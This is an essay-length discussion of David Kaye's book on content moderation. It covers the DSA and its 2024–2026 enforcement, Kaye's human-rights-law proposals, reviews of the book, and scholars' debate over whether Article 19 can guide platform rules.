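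Critics cite stronger numbers, such as those from a Justitia study of Danish Facebook pages that *Thoughts for the DSA* describes. Lawyers examined 2,400 comments that an algorithm had labelled hateful attacks and found that only 11 were illegal under Danish law. In June 2024, Reason's *E.U. Censorship Laws Mostly Suppress Legal Speech* reported similar conclusions from The Future of Free Speech.

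These studies show that most hateful comments are legal, so a platform that deletes them removes far more than the law requires. They can't show that NetzDG caused the deletions, because Facebook's own rules banned such comments worldwide. NetzDG probably does lead to excessive removal, since it penalizes platforms for removing too little but not for removing too much, but nobody has measured this convincingly.

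### What the Digital Services Act changed

In 2019 Kaye said that countries with strong legal traditions had missed a chance to regulate more creatively. The EU tried again with the Digital Services Act of 2022, which has applied in full since February 2024. Germany repealed most of NetzDG in May 2024.

The DSA addresses several of his complaints. When a platform removes or demotes a post, it must give the user a statement of reasons, whether it relies on a law or on its own terms of service. The user can complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not leave the decision on that complaint to software alone. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. Very small firms are exempt from most of these rules.

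The largest services, which reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month, have further duties. Every year they must assess the risks their systems create, including risks to free expression, and pay for an independent audit. They must also give approved researchers access to data, a step Kaye said Facebook had strongly resisted. The European Commission supervises these firms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

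Platforms still make the first decision on whether a post is illegal, and courts never review most of those decisions. The dispute bodies can't issue decisions that bind the platform. A platform risks liability if it ignores a well-founded complaint, but if it deletes a lawful post, it mostly risks having to restore it. Users can now contest wrongful removals, which weakens the incentive to delete lawful posts that Kaye identified in NetzDG but doesn't remove it.

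The DSA also gives official standing to "trusted flaggers", bodies whose complaints platforms must handle first. Police units can apply for this status, which brings into the open some requests that officials once made by telephone but also gives the police priority without a court order. York (2026) reported in *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission* that the two free-expression groups had sent joint comments on the Commission's draft guidelines for the scheme.

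Meta's complaint forms were still a problem eight years after NetzDG's first reports. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta put unnecessary hurdles in front of people reporting illegal content. Meta promised to fix this, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made its promises legally binding. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reported that users would need two clicks to reach the form, down from between 11 and 20, and that Meta had four months to comply. Meta will also separate reports of illegal content from reports under its own terms, a distinction important to Kaye's argument. People appealing a removal will be able to write in a text box and attach three files. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, called the improvements superficial and said the problem of wrongful account suspensions remained unsolved.

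### Enforcement and the dispute with Washington

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers. It accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026 (Satellifacts, *Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). Chinese shopping sites received larger fines. The Commission fined Temu €200 million because its risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping and neglected Temu's own service (Sarah K, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026). In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million over counterfeit and unsafe goods, the largest fine to that date (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026).

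None of these fines punished a platform for leaving up a political opinion. The Commission has concentrated on products, children's safety and addictive design, although its work on design affects what people see. In November 2026 it told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

The US government nevertheless calls the DSA a form of censorship. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the fine on X as an attack on American platforms and the American people. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the DSA, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

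The critics' best example was a letter that Breton published in August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton reminded Musk of X's duties under the DSA, but he didn't order any removals or cite any illegal posts. Kaye had warned about this kind of informal pressure from officials, though Breton applied it in public and the Commission distanced itself from the letter.

The charge that the law singles out American companies is weaker. Nearly half of the companies with services designated as large are not American, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Techdirt reported in 2026 that the Trump administration's own investigators had found no EU internet censorship.

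Kaye's criticism of Europe differs from Washington's because he wants courts and public agencies to have more control over the platforms. The DSA has supplied much of that public oversight, but the range of content companies must police under it keeps growing. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies that include verifying advertisers and detecting scams proactively. Few people will defend scammers' freedom of expression, but Meta would still decide which advertisements were scams.

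## What does Kaye propose, and how did reviewers and scholars respond?

Kaye wants the public to take part in "making, interpreting, and enforcing" platform rules, a phrase the Dangerous Speech Project quotes from the book. He wants companies to write their rules in the open and governments to stop telling them which kinds of posts to delete.

### The proposals

Kaye's first proposal, in a passage that Porchlight Books quotes, is that human rights law should become "the explicit standard" for moderation decisions, and that each platform's own rules should incorporate it.

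He also asks for two kinds of openness, which he distinguished in an interview about the book. The first concerns how a company makes its rules. A new Facebook rule on hate speech comes out of a long bureaucratic process, but it can look improvised from outside. Kaye wants companies to open that process, take public comments and explain how they arrived at the rule.

The other concerns enforcement. Companies would publish their reasons in individual cases, and these reasons would build up into what Kaye calls "platform case law". Suppose YouTube restores a teacher's film of a Nazi rally because it is a history lesson, and publishes that reason. The next teacher whose video is removed can cite the decision, and YouTube has to follow it or explain why her case is different. No company could write an opinion on each of the millions of posts it removes, so the case law would have to come from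 a small selection of disputes.

Kaye proposes that governments take their removal requests to court and regulate process instead of content. For example, a law could require platforms to give reasons and hear appeals without ordering them to delete insults within 24 hours.

Kaye's June 2019 essay *A New Constitution for Content Moderation* suggests wider oversight through "social media councils", which companies would develop with activists, academics and civil society leaders. He had press councils in mind, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extracts from his 2018 UN report. Press councils hear complaints about newspapers, and many depend on the newspapers' willingness to accept their rulings. A social media council without legal powers would similarly depend on Facebook's goodwill.

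Readers who summarised the book's conclusion on Goodreads mention further ideas, including moderation offices in individual countries and programmes to protect users at particular risk, such as migrants.

### Answering a censoring government

Suppose a government orders Facebook to delete posts that criticise its army. Facebook can reply that the posts don't break its terms of service, but it wrote those terms and could change them tomorrow. If it has based its rules on Article 19, it can reply that the order violates a treaty that the government has probably ratified. Kaye thought the first answer "much less convincing" to authoritarians, in a line from his essay that evelyn douek (2021) quotes in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*. (She is a legal scholar and writes her name in lower case.)

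In his 2018 report, Kaye added the condition that companies "play by similar rules". A platform that deletes lawful criticism whenever advertisers complain cannot credibly invoke Article 19 against a government.

Even a consistent company will often lose to a government, because the government can shut the service down. Kaye conceded this in the interview, although he thought companies had more leverage than they sometimes admit. In August 2020 Thailand ordered Facebook to block a group with a million members that criticised the king, which Thai law forbids. Facebook invoked human rights law and said it would challenge the order, but it blocked the group in the meantime.

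Benesch (2020), in *But Facebook's Not a Country*, also expected human rights arguments to help with some governments, and thought Myanmar would struggle to ban Facebook because so much of life there depended on it. The army blocked Facebook in February 2021, days after seizing power. Human rights arguments probably work best on governments that care about their reputation for respecting rights, which aren't the ones that worry Kaye most.

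### The Pelosi video

In May 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread widely after somebody slowed it down so that she seemed to slur her words. YouTube removed it. Facebook left it up, showed it to fewer people and attached fact-checkers' notes. KQED's *'Speech Police' Navigates Social Media Regulation, Free Speech Concerns* recounts that while others called on Facebook to take it down, Kaye tweeted a "homework assignment" asking people to draft a rule that would prohibit the video but protect satire, humour and political speech.

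Under the three-part test, a platform first needs a clear public rule. It can't remove the video merely because its staff find it outrageous. A rule against all altered video would be clear, but it would cover slow-motion replays and much satire. A rule against video that misleads viewers about what somebody said or did comes closer, though a moderator would still have to decide how many viewers must mistake satire for fact before it counts as misleading. The test excludes secret and hopelessly vague rules and leaves the company to choose among the rest. Kaye said in the interview that better detection software doesn't remove that choice, because somebody still has to decide what it should look for. He also didn't know how the companies had treated earlier doctored videos, which he could have learned if there had been published case law.

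The platform must next name a legitimate aim, which is easy because the Covenant allows limits that protect people's reputations. But Benesch warns that companies could use "rights and reputations" as a "giant umbrella" for almost any removal. Human rights bodies also generally expect politicians to tolerate more ridicule than private citizens. The platform might instead cite voters' interest in accurate information, but then it would be deciding what is true, and Kaye doubts that companies should do that.

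The necessity test gives the most guidance. A platform could label the video as slowed, link to the original or recommend it less, and it should delete the video only if milder measures won't work. Facebook's response fits this better than YouTube's. Benesch, following the legal scholar Evelyn Mary Aswad, wants companies to study whether such measures achieve their aim and to publish the results. But two companies could both claim to have applied the test and still reach different decisions. If a third of the people who saw the label still believed that Pelosi was drunk, one company could call the label a failure and delete the video, while another could call it good enough.

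### The reviews

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review, called it "an essential contribution" and highlighted Kaye's remark that "fighting disinformation begins with governments telling the truth". Library Journal recommended it to readers who had followed the history of online expression, and admired how Kaye combines the politics of platform content with European efforts to regulate it. Neither reviewer discussed in any detail whether the proposals would work.

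Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, called the proposals "sensible" and "modest" in his Boing Boing review. He agreed with Kaye that the backlash against technology companies was giving them more power, but he blamed the problem on decades of bad antitrust policy. Human rights standards would not make Facebook smaller, and Kaye said in the interview that he was not an expert on competition. Doctorow was not an entirely detached reviewer, since the distributor Ingram Academic prints his praise at the top of its page for the book and NetGalley lists it as advance praise.

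The Porchlight Books reviewer was the most enthusiastic about human rights law, arguing that the Universal Declaration offers order as an alternative to both chaos and control. The reviewer also wanted to end private power over public speech, whereas Kaye's plan leaves the companies running their platforms.

The sharpest complaints came from readers on Goodreads, although about three quarters of the book's 229 raters there gave it four or five stars. David Wineberg called it "a superficial skim of the issue". Another reader said that Kaye disregarded the companies' dependence on advertisers. That is too harsh, because Kirkus quotes him on how much money the companies make by serving up one video after another. But he doesn't explain how they would afford to put the public first. A third reader wanted a better roadmap for getting companies and governments to adopt any of his ideas.

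Unlike other reviewers, the Dangerous Speech Project applied the proposals to a real dispute. On 30 May 2019, a few days before the book came out, the Vox journalist Carlos Maza tweeted evidence that the conservative YouTuber Steven Crowder had repeatedly attacked his ethnicity and sexual orientation. YouTube replied that Crowder's words were hurtful but didn't break its harassment rules, because he was debating Maza's opinions. After a day of criticism, it cut off Crowder's advertising income. It then said it would restore the income if he removed a link to his T-shirts, and after more criticism it said he would have to do more.

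YouTube announced new rules against supremacist content on the same day it cut off Crowder's income. In applying them, it mistakenly stripped advertising from a history teacher and from a journalist who documented far-right rallies. Crowder and his supporters blamed Maza for the new rules and harassed him more.

The Dangerous Speech Project argues that Crowder could not have used those rules against Maza if YouTube had said months earlier that it was working on them. A single reasoned decision would also have been better than a string of contradictory tweets. Maza got an answer partly because he had thousands of followers, unlike most people who report harassment.

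All of this supports Kaye's proposals on openness more than his case for using human rights law. The review says YouTube needs clearer principles, "whether it is Kaye's proposed human rights framework or something else". The three-part test would have made YouTube explain itself, but it wouldn't have settled whether Crowder should lose his videos, his income or neither.

Academic reviews of the book seem to be scarce. Scholars have argued instead about its central proposal, usually starting from Kaye's 2018 UN report.

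### Does the law constrain companies?

In her critique, douek asks why the companies accepted human rights law so readily if it would restrain them. Her test is whether a company lawyer who consults the law would feel compelled to adopt a policy that the company would not have adopted anyway. In easy cases the lawyer would not, because Facebook doesn't need a treaty to know that incitement to genocide is wrong. In hard cases the legal authorities often disagree or have yet to rule. For example, the European Union's top court has held that EU law permits orders to filter some posts, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint. A company can therefore cite the court to justify an upload filter or the Convention to justify not having one.

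Human rights law is also a poor fit for much everyday moderation. As douek notes, Facebook took down 35.7 million items for adult nudity between April and June 2020. Human rights law would stop a state from banning most such material, but a platform that had to carry it would become a very different service.

She suspects that companies like human rights law partly because it requires so little of them. Facebook had published four human rights assessments of its work in developing countries. Together they were shorter than its civil rights audit for the United States, and their recommendations were mostly common sense. Researchers who watched Facebook's staff write rules did not see them refer to specific human rights norms.

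Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, sees the law's openness as an advantage. The Covenant requires states to prohibit only two kinds of speech, war propaganda and incitement. For other speech, it provides a process for making restrictions, so a dating app and Facebook can both follow it and arrive at different rules.

Benesch agrees with douek that companies can't apply human rights law as it stands, and she spends much of her paper trying to adapt it. She would remove national security from the list of aims that can justify restricting speech, because a company has no national security to protect, but she would keep public health. Companies would have to publish the detailed manuals that their moderators use. Companies say this would help people game the rules. Benesch replies that any law lets people stay just on the right side of the line, and if that is a problem, the line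 is in the wrong place. She would also relax the usual requirement that incitement create an imminent risk, because once mass violence is imminent, it is usually too late for a company to prevent it.

This answers part of the criticism. A company that published its manuals and tested milder penalties before deleting posts would be constrained, whatever it decided about nudity. But douek points out that courts in many countries use much the same test under their own constitutions, so a company could adopt the process without mentioning human rights. She also doubts that platforms can give every user an individual hearing. Kaye's report suggested company or industry ombudsmen for this, while she would design the whole system around the errors it will inevitably make. She still considers human rights law the "least-worst option" because nobody has proposed a compelling alternative.

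### Who gets to interpret it?

Brenda Dvoskin, another legal scholar, is more concerned about who would fill the gaps. In *Neutral Governance*, published under the name Dvoskin Dannecker, she points out that "provided by law" normally means that a parliament or court made the rule. Kaye and his allies have reduced this to requiring that the rule be clear and public. Benesch defends the change by citing the UN Human Rights Committee, which accepts a norm as law if people can find it and understand it. That may be good legal authority, but even when Facebook's rules are clear, they are made by a company that nobody elected.

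Dvoskin finds the same difficulty in the claim that the whole world has agreed to human rights law. Its advocates cite how many states have ratified the Covenant. Yet Kaye tells companies to follow it rather than "the varying laws of States", and Aswad opposes a new negotiation because powerful countries with poor records on free speech would dominate it. Her worry is reasonable, but if states can't be trusted to revise the rules, experts will end up deciding what the rules mean. Dvoskin (2023), in *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, concludes that the model "shifts power to experts under the illusion of empowering the people".

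A related criticism comes from scholars in a school called Third World Approaches to International Law, who argue that colonial powers shaped many of the rules lawyers now present as universal. Kaye also worries in the book about "digital colonialism", meaning American companies governing debate in countries they hardly know. A UN treaty would be an improvement on rules from California, but it would give people in Kashmir more say only if they also took part in applying it. Kaye's proposals for local offices and councils are therefore more relevant to this objection than Article 19 is.

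Di Stefano (2024), in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, replies that all international law gains its content through interpretation. Over the years, for instance, interpreters have lowered the threshold for what counts as torture and extended protection to LGBT people. Gaps in the law on moderation may therefore be a sign that the law is still developing. Di Stefano (2025) expands the argument in *International human rights law in content moderation and the risks of 'misdiagnosing'*.

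This is a good answer to the complaint that human rights law is vague. It answers Dvoskin less well, because states have given international courts and UN committees a mandate to interpret treaties, but have not given one to Meta's policy staff. Di Stefano herself suggests that people who complain about vagueness may actually be objecting to the legitimacy of the interpreters.

### The First Amendment objection

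Writers at the Cato Institute start from the company's rights. Inserra (2024) argues in *A Guide to Content Moderation for Policymakers* that a company expresses its own preferences through moderation, and that governments that interfere violate its rights and chill innovation. On this view, Facebook may choose to adopt Article 19, but a regulator may not require it to. The two legal traditions conflict here because the First Amendment protects corporations' speech and international human rights law does not.

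When his interviewers from Cato raised the point, Kaye accepted that American companies have a right to decide what their platforms look like. He added that Americans can also turn to broadcasters, newspapers and podcasts. He thought governments had better grounds to regulate in countries where one or two American platforms dominate public debate. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives an American court no reason to uphold such a regulation in the United States.

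Another of the interviewers, Paul Matzko, feared that a right to "expression" would invite governments to promote some speech over other speech. He said officials had used the Fairness Doctrine, which required American broadcasters to air opposing views, to punish unpopular opinions in the 1960s and 1970s. His colleague Will Duffield didn't think the wording of the right would have that effect. Duffield also agreed with Kaye that human rights law was more restrictive than the First Amendment but not much more restrictive than most platforms' existing rules.

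### What Facebook adopted

Facebook said in 2019 that it would look to international human rights standards when judging whether a newsworthy post should stay up. Benesch noted that taking account of those standards is very different from putting them at the core of a decision. In March 2021 the company, now Meta, published a corporate human rights policy that committed it to respect the rights in the Covenant and follow the UN Guiding Principles.

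The Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review some of its moderation decisions, had begun publishing rulings two months earlier. It applies the three-part test from Article 19. Meta must carry out the Board's decision on an individual post but may reject its broader recommendations.

One of the Board's first cases concerned an Instagram post from Brazil that showed the symptoms of breast cancer. Facebook's software had removed the post because some of the photographs showed nipples. The company's rules allowed such pictures for raising awareness of the disease, and Facebook restored the post once the Board took up the case. The Board still issued a ruling, which accepted the aims of the nudity rule but found the removal unnecessary. It also recommended that Facebook tell users when software had removed their posts.

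Article 19 changed little in this case by the test douek proposes, because Facebook's existing exception already protected the post. The recommendation was more useful because it addressed the secrecy Kaye complains about. Dvoskin observed in 2021 that the Board had so far found a legitimate aim behind every Facebook rule it reviewed, even the very broad ban on nudity. If the Board accepts any aim as legitimate, Article 19's legitimate-aim requirement doesn't restrain anyone.

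A bigger test of Meta's human rights policy came in January 2025, when the company narrowed its filters and relaxed its hate speech rules. That April, when the new rules had been in force for more than three months, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without saying publicly what human rights assessment, if any, it had made.
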